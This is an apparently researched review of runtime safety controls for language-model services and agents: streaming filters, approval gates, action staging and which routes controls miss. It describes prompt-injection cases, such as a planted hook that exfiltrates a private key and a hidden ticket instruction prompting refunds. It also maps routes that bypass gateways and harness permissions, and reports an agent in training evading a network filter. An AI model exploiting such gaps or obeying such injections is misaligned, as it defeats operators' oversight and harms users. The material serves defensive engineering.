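The policy that evaluates once, after 64 tokens, never evaluates the rest of the answer. In a 1,000-token answer, 936 tokens go out based only on an evaluation of the prompt and the first 64 tokens. That doesn't meet the guarantee stated at the start, which requires a verdict on the same content that goes out. The policy that evaluates after every token comes much closer to meeting it.

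Evaluation after every token wasn't more accurate overall than a single evaluation, however. Without either policy, 39.4% of HarmBench prompts led to a harmful answer from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The single evaluation reduced this to 3.3%, and evaluation after every token reduced it to 5.5%. Refusals of harmless test prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1% with the single evaluation and to 5.2% with evaluation after every token. On a second collection of adversarial prompts, evaluation after every token did slightly better, with 6.3% against 6.7%. An operator may have to choose between the policy with better average results and the one that supports a claim about every token.

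The checks themselves need little computing. With each type of check that Zhang and colleagues tested, the server kept at least 96.4% of its normal throughput, the amount of text it produces per second. It kept only 35% to 49% when the same check was attached through ordinary Python code. An output filter using Llama Guard 3 added 9.6% to processing time, while the single evaluation added 3.7%.

Throughput is a poor measure of how long a user waits. In the tested version, LMSM holds the whole answer until the model has finished, so users see nothing until then, even when the server runs at 96% of its normal speed. Zhang and colleagues note that the design would also allow streaming, which would hold each token only until the checks that cover it are complete.

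The evidence for LMSM comes from its designers. They tested the safety policies on two small models running on one graphics processor, using single questions rather than conversations. The software doesn't yet support splitting a model across several processors, which the largest models need. Its design also assumes that the operator and the serving software can be trusted, so tamper resistance has to come from elsewhere.

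### Six ways to place the checks

LMSM was tested for whether its checks run, while *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) compared where to put a check. The US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, in May 2023 after the chatbot recommended calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins to people seeking help with eating disorders. Tessa followed scripts and didn't use a generative model, but it had no final check on what it sent, and a generative chatbot can have the same gap.

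For the test, a language model wrote 50 harmful prompts, which asked for dieting advice directly or in disguise, and 50 harmless ones. Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, wrote the answers and acted as the judge.

| Safeguard | Harmful prompts blocked, of 50 | Time | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fixed filter on the input | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
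| Model judging the input | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Model judging the output | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Model judging both input and output | 50 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Time and tokens are shown as multiples of what the version without safeguards uses. The strict system prompt gives the model standing instructions, and the fixed filter searches for listed words and number patterns.

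The paper contradicts itself about how many prompts were blocked by the model that judges the input. It gives 50 in its table but 47 in the text, where it explains that the other three looked harmless but drew harmful answers. If 47 is right, those three cases are a reason to check the output as well, but if 50 is right, the test gives no reason to prefer either position for the check.

Reddy and Reddy favour the version with a single call, in which the model writes its answer and then a verdict in a fixed format. A delivery gate holds the answer until it has read the verdict. It discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable, so it fails closed. The verdict comes last so that the model can take the whole answer into account, which means users can't see the answer as it is being written. The full design also searches the held text for calorie figures and banned phrases. If the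 search finds any in an answer that the model labelled safe, the gate refuses or passes the case to a person.

The same model writes the answer and judges it, so whatever misled it into giving bad advice may also mislead it into approving that advice. Reddy and Reddy recommend a judge from a different model family, but they reused Gemma 2 because they had limited computing power and wanted the test to be easy to repeat.

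A test this small can still show that some placements are much worse than others, because the gaps between 11, 26 and 50 are too large to be luck. A perfect score is less conclusive, because a judge that misses 5.8% of harmful prompts would still catch all 50 about one time in twenty ($0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$). This calculation applies only to prompts like these, which a model wrote on request.

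The larger problem is that Reddy and Reddy report no results for the 50 harmless prompts, although their method included counting how many of them each safeguard flagged. A gate that refused every request would also have blocked all 50 harmful prompts. This matters a lot for a fail-closed gate, because it turns every verdict that a small model writes in the wrong format into a refusal.

### How long the user waits

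A service that wants to stream its answers can hold everything, hold a limited window of text, or show the text at once and try to retract it later. Suppose the insurance assistant writes a 400-token answer at 50 tokens per second, and each check takes 0.3 seconds whatever the length of the text. If the service holds $w$ tokens at a time, the model writes $s$ tokens per second and a check takes $d$ seconds, the first text appears after

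$$T = \frac{w}{s} + d$$

Holding the whole output means $w = 400$, so the user waits 8.3 seconds. With a window of 50 tokens, the wait is 1.3 seconds. Suppose a customer's private details begin at token 151.

| Method | First text | Last text | Checks | The private details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hold everything | 8.3 s | 8.3 s | 1 | Never appear |
| Hold 50 tokens at a time | 1.3 s | 8.3 s | 8 | Never appear, but the 150 tokens before them do |
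| Show and retract | 0.02 s | 8.0 s | 8 | Appear at 3.02 s, retracted at 4.3 s at the earliest |

The last two columns describe the same answer in two cases. The number of checks and the time of the last text are calculated as if nothing were wrong with the answer.

The window seems the obvious choice here because it cuts the wait by seven seconds and still keeps the private details off the screen. But a window that is too small can make the answer finish later. The model fills a 10-token window every 0.2 seconds, while each check takes 0.3 seconds. If the checks run one after another, they fall behind, and the answer finishes after 12.2 seconds, later than if the service had held the whole answer.

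More checks also mean more reading. If each one rereads the answer from the start, the eight checks read 1,800 tokens in total instead of 400. Reading only the newest window each time avoids this, but a check can then miss something that crosses a boundary, such as an account number split between two windows.

Patterns of a known length have an exact solution. If the longest forbidden number has 22 characters, the service keeps back the last 21 characters of each window until it has checked them together with the next one. Harmful meaning has no such fixed length. Several paragraphs that are harmless separately can add up to something that a check would refuse as a whole, and by then the early paragraphs are on the screen. Checking by window therefore guarantees only that each piece passed a check together with the text before it. Under its policy of evaluating every token, LMSM intervened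 after a median of 14 tokens, so a streaming version would typically have shown about a dozen tokens of an answer before refusing the rest.

Commercial gateways offer several of these choices. F5 collects the model's entire answer, checks it and returns it in one piece, even to an application that asked for streaming. MuleSoft has a setting for the minimum number of characters to collect before a check. Amazon Bedrock holds one or more pieces of the answer until the guardrail has scanned them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, but it also has an asynchronous mode. An administrator who has made a guardrail compulsory should therefore find out which mode the company's applications use.

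### Correcting text that the user has already seen

Polish research institutions built PLLuM, a family of open language models for Polish, with a proxy called Guard that checks requests and answers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes for answers.

In the first mode, Guard waits for the complete answer. If a check flags a passage, Guard can have the model revise it. Guard then checks the revised answer before sending it, as binding requires.

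In streaming mode, Guard holds one sentence at a time and forwards it once it has passed. At the first violation, it stops the answer and sends a refusal. It doesn't attempt corrections, since the user may already have the earlier sentences. Kocoń and colleagues note that rewriting an answer midway would require the user's application to take text back.

A window that ends with a sentence is easier to judge than one that stops after 50 tokens, but its length and the wait vary. Guard classified 94% of items correctly in a test with 1,600 prompts. Kocoń and colleagues don't give separate results for the two modes, so it is unclear how much accuracy Guard loses without the end of the answer.

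### Azure's option to stream before filtering

Microsoft's Azure still lets customers show text before the filter has finished. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Content streaming* listed this option, called Asynchronous Filter, as generally available to all customers. A settings template published in Microsoft's documentation in June 2026 also included it. By default, Azure holds each piece of text until the filter has passed it.

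With Asynchronous Filter, the service sends text token by token, and the filter checks it afterward. Azure promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and then the stream stops. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at the speed in the example. Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of a Beatles song. When the filter flagged the text, the service had already sent the 991 characters covered by the filter's report.

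The customer's application is responsible for removing those characters from the screen. If it doesn't act on the warning, they stay there. Even if it does, a person may already have read the text, or another program may have acted on it. The hold premise fails in this mode by design, and Microsoft acknowledges the trade-off. It recommends the default for public chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the faster mode for internal tools and creative writing. Customers who choose the faster mode may also lose Microsoft's copyright protection for material that the filter flags late.

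When the option was new, Microsoft (2023) required customers to apply for it and approved only trusted ones with suitable uses. Now anyone with permission to edit the filter settings can switch it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, passes on users' advice to switch on the option when answers arrive slowly and in large chunks. The chunks appear because the system holds each window of output until its checks finish. A developer who follows the advice to fix a slow display may not realise that it also removes the hold.

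An application could still keep some of the protection. Azure's messages include the position up to which the filter has finished, so the application could receive the text early but display it only up to that point. Readers would then see only text that the filter has finished checking, provided that nobody changes the application.

The default mode can also let text through unchecked. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the normal success code, with an error message among the filter results, so the customer's application has to look for that message and withhold the answer if it finds one. MuleSoft's gateway, which sends text to Azure's separate content-safety service, instead rejects the request if that service fails or exceeds a time limit, five seconds by default. An administrator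 can choose to let traffic through in those cases.

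## Approval gates that stop one action while others go ahead

An agent's actions can also wait for a decision, often from a person. The insurance company might let its assistant look up claims freely but require a manager's approval for every refund. Many agent frameworks can pause for such a decision. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Khan tested these pauses and found that a framework can request approval at the right moment and still carry out another action while the manager is reading the request.

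### Four promises of a stop button

Khan takes the names and documentation of these controls to imply four promises:

1. While the system waits for approval, no action that needs approval happens.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. When the agent resumes after an approval, each action happens once.
4. After a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more happens.

Framework developers seldom state these promises outright. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the documentation for LangGraph's approval feature, describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution". The graph is the whole set of steps in the agent's program, so a reader could easily assume that everything stops.

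To test the promises, Khan wrote minimal programs that contain no language model, so a model's unpredictable behaviour could not have caused the result. A fixed script proposes the actions, and each action adds a line to a log when it takes effect. He defined in advance what would count as a violation, such as a log entry between the pause and the decision. He tested six frameworks, two of which are versions of LangGraph in different programming languages.

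| Framework | Parallel action during the pause | Repeat after approval | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate to test | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before the late error message |

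None of the six kept all the promises. In all five that have an approval gate, a parallel action went ahead while another waited for approval. That breaks the second promise too, because a rejection can't undo an action that has already happened.

### Why the parallel action goes ahead

LangGraph runs an agent's program in rounds, and steps that are ready at the same time run side by side. Suppose the assistant proposes a refund and, in parallel, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The refund has an approval step in front of it. With invented times, the sequence looks like this:

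| Time | Refund | Email |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reaches the approval step and pauses | Starts |
| 40 ms | Waits | The mail server accepts the message |
| 50 ms | The round ends and the manager receives the request | Finished |
| 2 minutes | The manager rejects the refund | The customer has already read the message |

A faster manager wouldn't help, because the approval request arrives only after the round is over. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the second action got through every time. In a demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

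He also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval step. All 577 actions that shared a round with that step went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own branch.

As the last figure shows, an action behind an approval step did wait for the decision. The actions that got through were on other branches, with no approval step in front of them. Whether LangGraph works as promised depends on whether "pause" applies to the whole program or only one branch. Developers who know the difference can put the email after the refund instead of on a parallel branch.

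Some designers deliberately let other work continue. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent waiting for approval can go on with other tasks, so one risky operation doesn't block the whole session. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, checks permissions and gets confirmation for calls before running them in batches. That order would prevent the leak, provided the whole batch waits for every confirmation.

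Khan argues that designers have only three choices if an approval step suspends only its own branch. They can make every parallel action wait, accept that some will go ahead, or require a separate component to authorize each action just before it takes effect. He chose the third for his own repair.

### How often models propose both actions together

The leak occurs only when a model proposes the approval-gated action together with another one. Khan gave five models ten tasks, with 100 runs of each. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, proposed such a combination in 14% of the runs where it called the gated tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The other three models almost never did, but they also never combined two harmless calls, so Khan suspected that the shared service he used to reach them was responsible. Through other providers, Llama 3.3 proposed the combination in 8% of runs, a newer Gemini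 model in 2% and a newer DeepSeek model in none.

Khan then ran four models in LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened in every run in which a model proposed the actions together. Khan acknowledges that this was close to inevitable, because his test program put the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often models propose actions together.

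The results were different on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. None of the 71 batches with a gated call also contained a harmless lookup, though nine of GPT-4o's 52 such batches contained two or more actions that change something. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures in these frameworks, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another.

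The gap therefore rarely shows in practice, but only because of how the models usually behave. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each involved two independent actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model proposed both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause the combination. With a malicious instruction hidden in a support ticket, GPT-4o proposed a refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with seven for Claude.

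### Repeats, late effects and lost approvals

After an approval, LangGraph reruns the paused step from the beginning, as LangChain's *add human in the loop* explains. If a step charges a customer's card and then asks a manager to approve the receipt, the customer is charged again after the manager approves. The developer can prevent this by moving the charge into an earlier step. *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, calls this workaround "ceremony forced by the runtime". LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by saving completed work and not running it again.

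Cancellation fails for the more basic reason that some tools can't be stopped once they start. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool, but it can't safely stop one running on a separate thread. The program may report that it has cancelled the run just before the tool completes an action, such as sending an email. JavaScript can't interrupt even an asynchronous tool. *Agentao* has a similar limit, since it passes a cancellation only to tools that support it. Timeouts have the same weakness, which OpenAI's framework avoids by not allowing time limits on tools it can't stop.

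Someone reading the logs later can't treat a record of a stop command as proof that every enforcement point received or applied it, or a missing acknowledgement as proof that the command failed to arrive. Abak (2026) makes both points in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body.

Approval gates can also fail to carry out actions that a person has approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rejected actions stop and approved ones finish. In Google's agent framework, when a person approved two parallel cancellations in one combined reply, only one was carried out. None were lost when the approvals came in separate replies. After a pause, CrewAI didn't run 336 of 672 approved actions because it saved the decision but didn't reschedule the remaining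 work. It did stop all 672 rejected actions. Khan's table lists no approval gate for CrewAI because he tested a feature that asks for feedback after a tool has run, whereas Deng and colleagues attached the approval to a step in a longer workflow.

A lost approval is mainly a nuisance, though it gives people a reason to switch the gate off, but a rejection that has no effect is more serious. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows written for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In four of them, the protected action went ahead after the person chose "Reject". Three of the four never checked the person's answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch, which set the status to "Approved". All four would pass an inspection that looked only for an approval step.

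LangGraph and OpenAI's framework completed the approved actions in the valid tests by Deng and colleagues. This is compatible with Khan's results, because Deng and colleagues tracked the action that a person had decided on, while Khan tracked the action running alongside it.

Approvals can also go out of date. In Agno, another framework tested by Deng and colleagues, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. A different payment then used up the reserve, and all four transfers in that test still went through.

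### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that a tool must ask before it does anything with an outside effect. The tool identifies the run and the action, and says whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through four questions in a fixed order:

1. Has someone cancelled this run? If so, it refuses.
2. Has it already released this action? If so, it refuses the duplicate.
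3. Has a person rejected this action? If so, it refuses.
4. Does the action need approval? If so, it holds the action until a person decides. Otherwise it releases it.

The tool acts only after the gate releases the action. The first check therefore stops a late email from a cancelled run, and the second stops a repeated card charge. Lookups and other harmless steps don't need a release, so they continue during a pause.

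In the insurance example, SoundGate holds the email only if the company has marked emails as needing approval. If the company has marked only refunds, the email still goes out while the manager is deciding, because SoundGate has no information that the email depends on the refund. The first promise covers only actions on the operator's list, so the operator has to anticipate that emails belong on it.

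Whether SoundGate recognises a duplicate depends on how developers name actions. A name such as "refund for order 417" stays the same when a step runs again. If the software generates a new name for every attempt, SoundGate treats the repeat as a new action. If two different refunds share a name, it refuses the second, but that error is at least visible.

With SoundGate in place, the 1,200 live runs had no leaks, and the violations Khan had found in the six frameworks no longer produced outside effects. Khan built both SoundGate and the tests, and nobody else has published a replication.

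### What the proofs cover

Khan verified the logic behind the four questions in several ways. One proof covers a mathematical model of SoundGate handling requests one at a time. A model checker examined every order of events for small numbers of runs and actions, about 75 million states in the largest case. A second proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions. Another tool checked the actual program with two threads competing for access.

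The main proofs are about the model, so Khan also needed evidence that the program behaves the same way. He ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and their results never differed. This is strong testing, but he does not call it a proof. Random testing also exposed a bug that could release a held action twice, and the model checker found another that recorded a rejection for an action already released.

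The proofs don't cover the compiler, the network or the disk, and they don't protect against a dishonest approver. Most importantly, they don't show that every action is submitted for approval.

SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it released all 20 legitimate writes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and at most 3.3. The conversations themselves took about 37 seconds. Approval was automatic, so these figures exclude the time a manager would need. Twenty writes are also too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. If SoundGate is down, the tools do not act.

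### From a coding rule to the operating system

The simplest way to make tools ask is to put a wrapper around each one, which takes 22 lines of Python. The wrapper is short, but finding every tool in a large program that needs one takes much longer. Khan therefore describes a series of stronger methods:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Every tool that developers wrapped | Any tool they forgot |
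| Automatic search of the code | Direct calls to known tools without a wrapper | Calls that the program selects while running, and calls inside other people's libraries |
| Network limits in the operating system | Any connection other than the one to SoundGate | Shared files, messages between local programs and shared memory |
| Limits on other system calls | Those three channels too, where the operator applies the limits | Flaws in the operating system, and any channel left open |

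Khan built one version of the network limits that runs the tool in an isolated network and another that uses eBPF to refuse connections. He recommends the eBPF version where the system supports it. For the last row, he blocked a test tool's access to files, local messages and shared memory, all of which it could use without the limits. Another rule can let a tool write only to its own folder. All these limits are features of Linux, and he hasn't built equivalents for other systems.

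Operating-system limits also reveal a missing wrapper. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool that sends email, the tool's connection fails and the developer sees an error. With wrappers alone, the tool would send the email and nobody would notice.

The same limits would stop a wrapped tool from reaching the mail server, even after SoundGate had released the email. A real deployment would need a component outside the restricted area to send it. This problem didn't arise in Khan's tests of the frameworks under these limits, because the tests used scripted actions that needed no outside service.

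### Deciding at the last moment

SoundGate holds an action until someone decides whether to allow it, but that person sees only what the agent has done so far. *Kairos*, published in October 2026, describes a monitor that holds the action but lets the agent continue as if it had happened, so the decision can be based partly on what the agent does next.

In the paper's example, an agent setting up a software project reads a guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so Kairos writes this one to a temporary copy of the project instead of refusing it or installing it in the real one. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. Kairos refuses to send the key and, with that evidence, also discards the hook, which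 was never added to the real project.

Whether Kairos can hold an action depends on the type of action. It can stage a file change in the copy. If the agent needs only a confirmation from an outgoing request, Kairos can delay the request and give the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the actual answer, as when it fetches a web page, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

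A written policy settles most cases. It allows an action if the values that control it, such as an address, come from a trusted source and the data is permitted to go to that destination. It blocks any action that an explicit rule forbids. Everything else goes to a judge, which can be a person but was a language model in the tests. The judge can't approve an action that the policy has blocked.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as without any defence. With a strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't settle, the agent completed only 42.7%, and the protection was about the same.

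The strict version neither held actions nor used a judge, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of asking a judge. A version whose judge had to answer immediately would have shown how much the later evidence helps. The benchmark also simulated its tools, so this test didn't use the real boundary around the agent.

Kairos would treat the refund and the email differently from the frameworks Khan tested. Its prototype keeps one group of held actions open at a time, and a new request that would change something outside the system forces a decision on that group first. If the refund is waiting, the email can't go out until the refund has been decided. But an email that arrives first and satisfies the policy still goes out before the refund reaches Kairos.

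An agent that works from placeholders also risks building on an action that Kairos later refuses. Kairos can discard the staged files but can't erase the refused action from the agent's working memory. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the success rate was 90% of its usual level when the agent continued past one held action, and 62% when it continued past two or more.

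## Which of an agent's routes to the outside world a control can see

SoundGate and Kairos can hold an action only if it reaches them. Khan used limits in the operating system to close the routes around his gate, but an operator who wants to do the same needs to know which routes exist. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can become an effect, such as a changed file or a sent message. They worked out which routes are covered by each of eight set-ups, ranging from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel. They then ran all eight and compared the controls' reports with the kernel's records. Unlike Son, Metere and Khan, they tested controls that other people had built.

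### Fifteen routes in six groups

The insurance company's assistant sends email through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents and usually receives its calls through MCP. A company that lists only its tool servers will miss most of the other routes. For an inventory, the 15 routes fit into six groups:

| Group | Routes | What to list |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers | Calls over the web, through a pipe to a program on the same machine, over another local connection, or from inside another tool | Every server and how the harness connects to it |
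| Local processes | Tool functions that work only in the harness's memory, the harness's own file and network operations, and programs that a tool call starts and waits for | Built-in tools and the programs they can start |
| Network connections | Direct connections to other machines, and requests to a helper program on the same machine | Reachable destinations and local helpers |
| Delegated agents | Tasks that the agent gives to another agent | Each agent and the rules it inherits |
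| Deferred jobs | Programs that keep running after the tool call ends, and jobs for a scheduler or similar service | Services that accept jobs from the agent |
| Messages outside tool calls | Requests for a tool server's stored documents or prompts, requests from a tool server back to the harness, and actions the harness takes on the model's plain text | Protocol features in use, and harnesses that act on plain text |

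Some of these routes look alike but differ in who can check them. If a tool call starts a program and waits for it to finish, approving the call also covers the program. If the program keeps running after the call ends, it can take new actions without new approval. A scheduled job is even harder to trace because the scheduler, not the harness, starts it later.

Toyoda and colleagues built the list by tracing how actions reach their effects in real harnesses and comparing the results with lists proposed by two AI models. This method is reasonable, but it can't prove that the list is complete. Son added six ungated system calls to his list for Governed MCP after he looked beyond the sandbox's own interface, and a company may well find a sixteenth route in its own software.

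### What each placement covers

The analysis gives each combination of route and set-up one of four results. A route is *checked* if it crosses a point where the control makes a decision. It is *bypassed* if it crosses no such point and nothing blocks it. It is *prevented* if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. It is *conditional* if the result depends on how a company has connected its systems.

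Three of the set-ups use a gateway. The first places it in front of web-based tool servers. The second adds forced network routing, which blocks every outgoing connection that doesn't go through the gateway. The third also sends local tool servers through the gateway. Another three put the control inside the harness, as a permission system, a permission system combined with a gateway, or a policy engine. These three share a column because their results are identical. The table omits the set-up with no control, where every route goes unchecked.

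| Route | Plain gateway | Gateway with forced routing | Forced routing, all tool servers through gateway | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-based tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server (two routes) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server called from inside another tool | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
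| Tool function in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Program that a tool call waits for | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Delegated agent | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Checked |
| Action on the model's plain text | Bypassed | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
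| Request for a server's documents or prompts | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
| Harness's own file and network operations | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Local helper program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that outlives its tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
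| Scheduled job | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Conditional |

A plain gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 routes, calls to web-based tool servers. Gateways are the largest group of products in the paper's survey, and a dozen of them, including LiteLLM, can occupy this position. A product can cover more routes if the operator configures it differently. LiteLLM, for example, can also handle local tool servers, according to its documentation.

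Forced routing closes the direct network route but doesn't examine the traffic, so its value depends entirely on the filter. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI paused work with its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent in training got past a network filter, and that the company's safety case had assumed the agent couldn't reach the live internet.

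The last five rows of the table are the routes that bypass every placement below the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining those placements gives the checks more information but no more coverage. This is right for those five routes if the table is right about them, but it is too strong as a general rule. By the paper's own table, a permission system in the harness checks five other routes but misses direct network connections, which forced routing prevents, so the two together would deal with six.

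The table is also doubtful in two places. It lists two routes as bypassed for a harness set-up that includes a gateway, but as only conditional for a gateway alone. Adding a permission system shouldn't make a gateway's coverage worse. The entry for the harness's own file operations is also doubtful, because the paper's example is Claude Code's built-in file tools, and a harness can check such tools before running them. When Li and colleagues tested Gemini CLI, its file tool blocked writes outside its assigned folder. The entry is convincing only for operations that the harness runs without a permission check.

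### What the kernel cannot tell from a system call

The kernel column is nearly full because programs can't open a file, start another program or connect to a network without going through the kernel. A control in the kernel misses only functions that work entirely in the harness's memory. A company that cared only about coverage would put every control in the kernel.

But a kernel sensor records very little about what an action means. When the insurance assistant opens a customer's file, the sensor records the file's path and the process that opened it. It doesn't record which tool the model called, which employee made the request, or what the file contains. When the assistant sends an email, the sensor records a connection to the mail server, while a gateway could read the message and find another customer's bank details in it. The sensor also records activity from unrelated programs on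 the same machine, and it works only on machines where the company has installed it.

"Checked" therefore means different things for different controls. A gateway can read all of a tool call's arguments, while a kernel control checking the same call can see only the connection. That is enough to enforce a rule that the assistant may contact only the company's mail server, but a kernel control can't enforce a rule about what the email contains, even if it checks every call.

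Higher-level controls have the opposite problem, because the description of an action can differ from what happens. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a guard, which examines proposed tool calls, with a sandbox, which restricts the tools as they run. For a file operation, the guard sees the path the model wrote, while the sandbox sees the location it leads to. For a web request, the guard sees the full text, while the sandbox sees only the destination.

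*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tries to get both kinds of information. It pauses system calls from a coding agent's tools before the kernel carries them out, and attaches the user's task, the tool's description and the model's stated reason for using the tool. Fixed rules settle common cases, and a language model decides the rest by judging how necessary and how safe each operation is. The less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

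One test tool validates a software patch, as described, but also deletes a system file that holds password data. The tool call looks harmless, so guards that check only tool calls either allowed it or blocked so many harmless calls that the agent couldn't work. An event monitor detected the deletion but stopped the process only after the file was gone. *AgentBouncer* blocked the deletion and let the rest of the task continue.

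Joos and Pradel tested their own defence, *AgentBouncer*, on 340 cases that combined 85 harmful goals with four kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded in 99.4% of cases without the defence and in 10.6% with it. The agent completed 71.5% of its ordinary tasks without the defence and 72.9% with it, so there was no sign that the defence made it less useful. Each ordinary task took 47 seconds longer with the defence.

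*AgentBouncer* saves time by reusing earlier verdicts, and it can extend permission for one file to everything in the same folder. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered permissions applies here, because a verdict depends on the task and the tool call, and a later call may have a different purpose. An operator who needs a fresh decision on every access would lose some of that speed.

### The test with 15 actions

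For the measurement in *guardscope*, a script replays the same 15 actions in every run, so no language model can change the result. The actions use only four of the 15 routes, so the matching numbers are a coincidence. Seven actions call tool servers, some over the web and some through a local pipe. The other eight write files, start programs, read credentials or make direct network connections.

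Before each run, the test program attempts an action that the control's policy forbids. The run begins only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would seem to have been bypassed. The program then replays the 15 actions while Tracee, an eBPF sensor, records what happens in the kernel.

Toyoda and colleagues check the control's log against the kernel record. An action counts as checked if the log contains a decision on it, and an effect in the kernel record with no decision in the log counts as a bypass. The program also flags a reported denial as a failure if the kernel record contains any sign of the denied action.

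Most runs used Pi, an agent harness that allows controls in all the positions. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the gateway, Pi's own permission system and policy engine were the controls inside the harness, and *ActPlane* was the kernel control. The paper gives most results by type of action, and its totals yield these counts:

| Set-up | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
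| No control | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Plain gateway | Web tool calls only | 0 | All others |
| Gateway with forced routing | Web tool calls only | 2 | All others |
| Forced routing, all tool servers through gateway | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Inside the harness (each of three versions) | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel, with *ActPlane* | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The harness controls checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. *ActPlane* checked none of the tool calls and seven of the other eight actions, one of which it blocked by killing a program as it started. A single coverage percentage would make the two look equally good, even though they checked no actions in common.

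The action that both missed was a network message that one of *ActPlane*'s documented gaps lets through, and forced routing prevented it. The results therefore suggest that none of the 15 actions would bypass all the controls if a company sent all tool calls through a gateway, forced its network traffic through the same gateway and added *ActPlane*. Nobody has run that combination, and each control would still monitor only its own part of what the agent does.

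*ActPlane*'s result is also much worse than expected from the table of placements. According to the table, a kernel control can check both kinds of tool call in the workload, but *ActPlane* had no hooks where those calls passed. Toyoda and colleagues say the run confirms their analysis because the kernel column is an upper limit, which a product reaches only if it monitors all the right events. A buyer who took the column to describe an actual product would be badly misled. *ActPlane* also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so a routine system update could disable the control. An operator should at least check that it has loaded after each update.

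### What the workload left out

The four routes in the workload were web-based tool servers, tool servers on a local pipe, the harness's own operations, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 routes, including every conditional result, come from analysis alone.

This matters most for the paper's best-known finding, that five routes bypass every placement below the kernel. The workload included only one of the five, the harness's own operations, which is the doubtful entry discussed earlier. The paper defines these as operations the harness performs without sending them through its permission system, so the permission system was bound to miss them. The argument for the other four is plausible, especially for scheduled jobs and programs that outlive their tool calls, but nobody has measured them.

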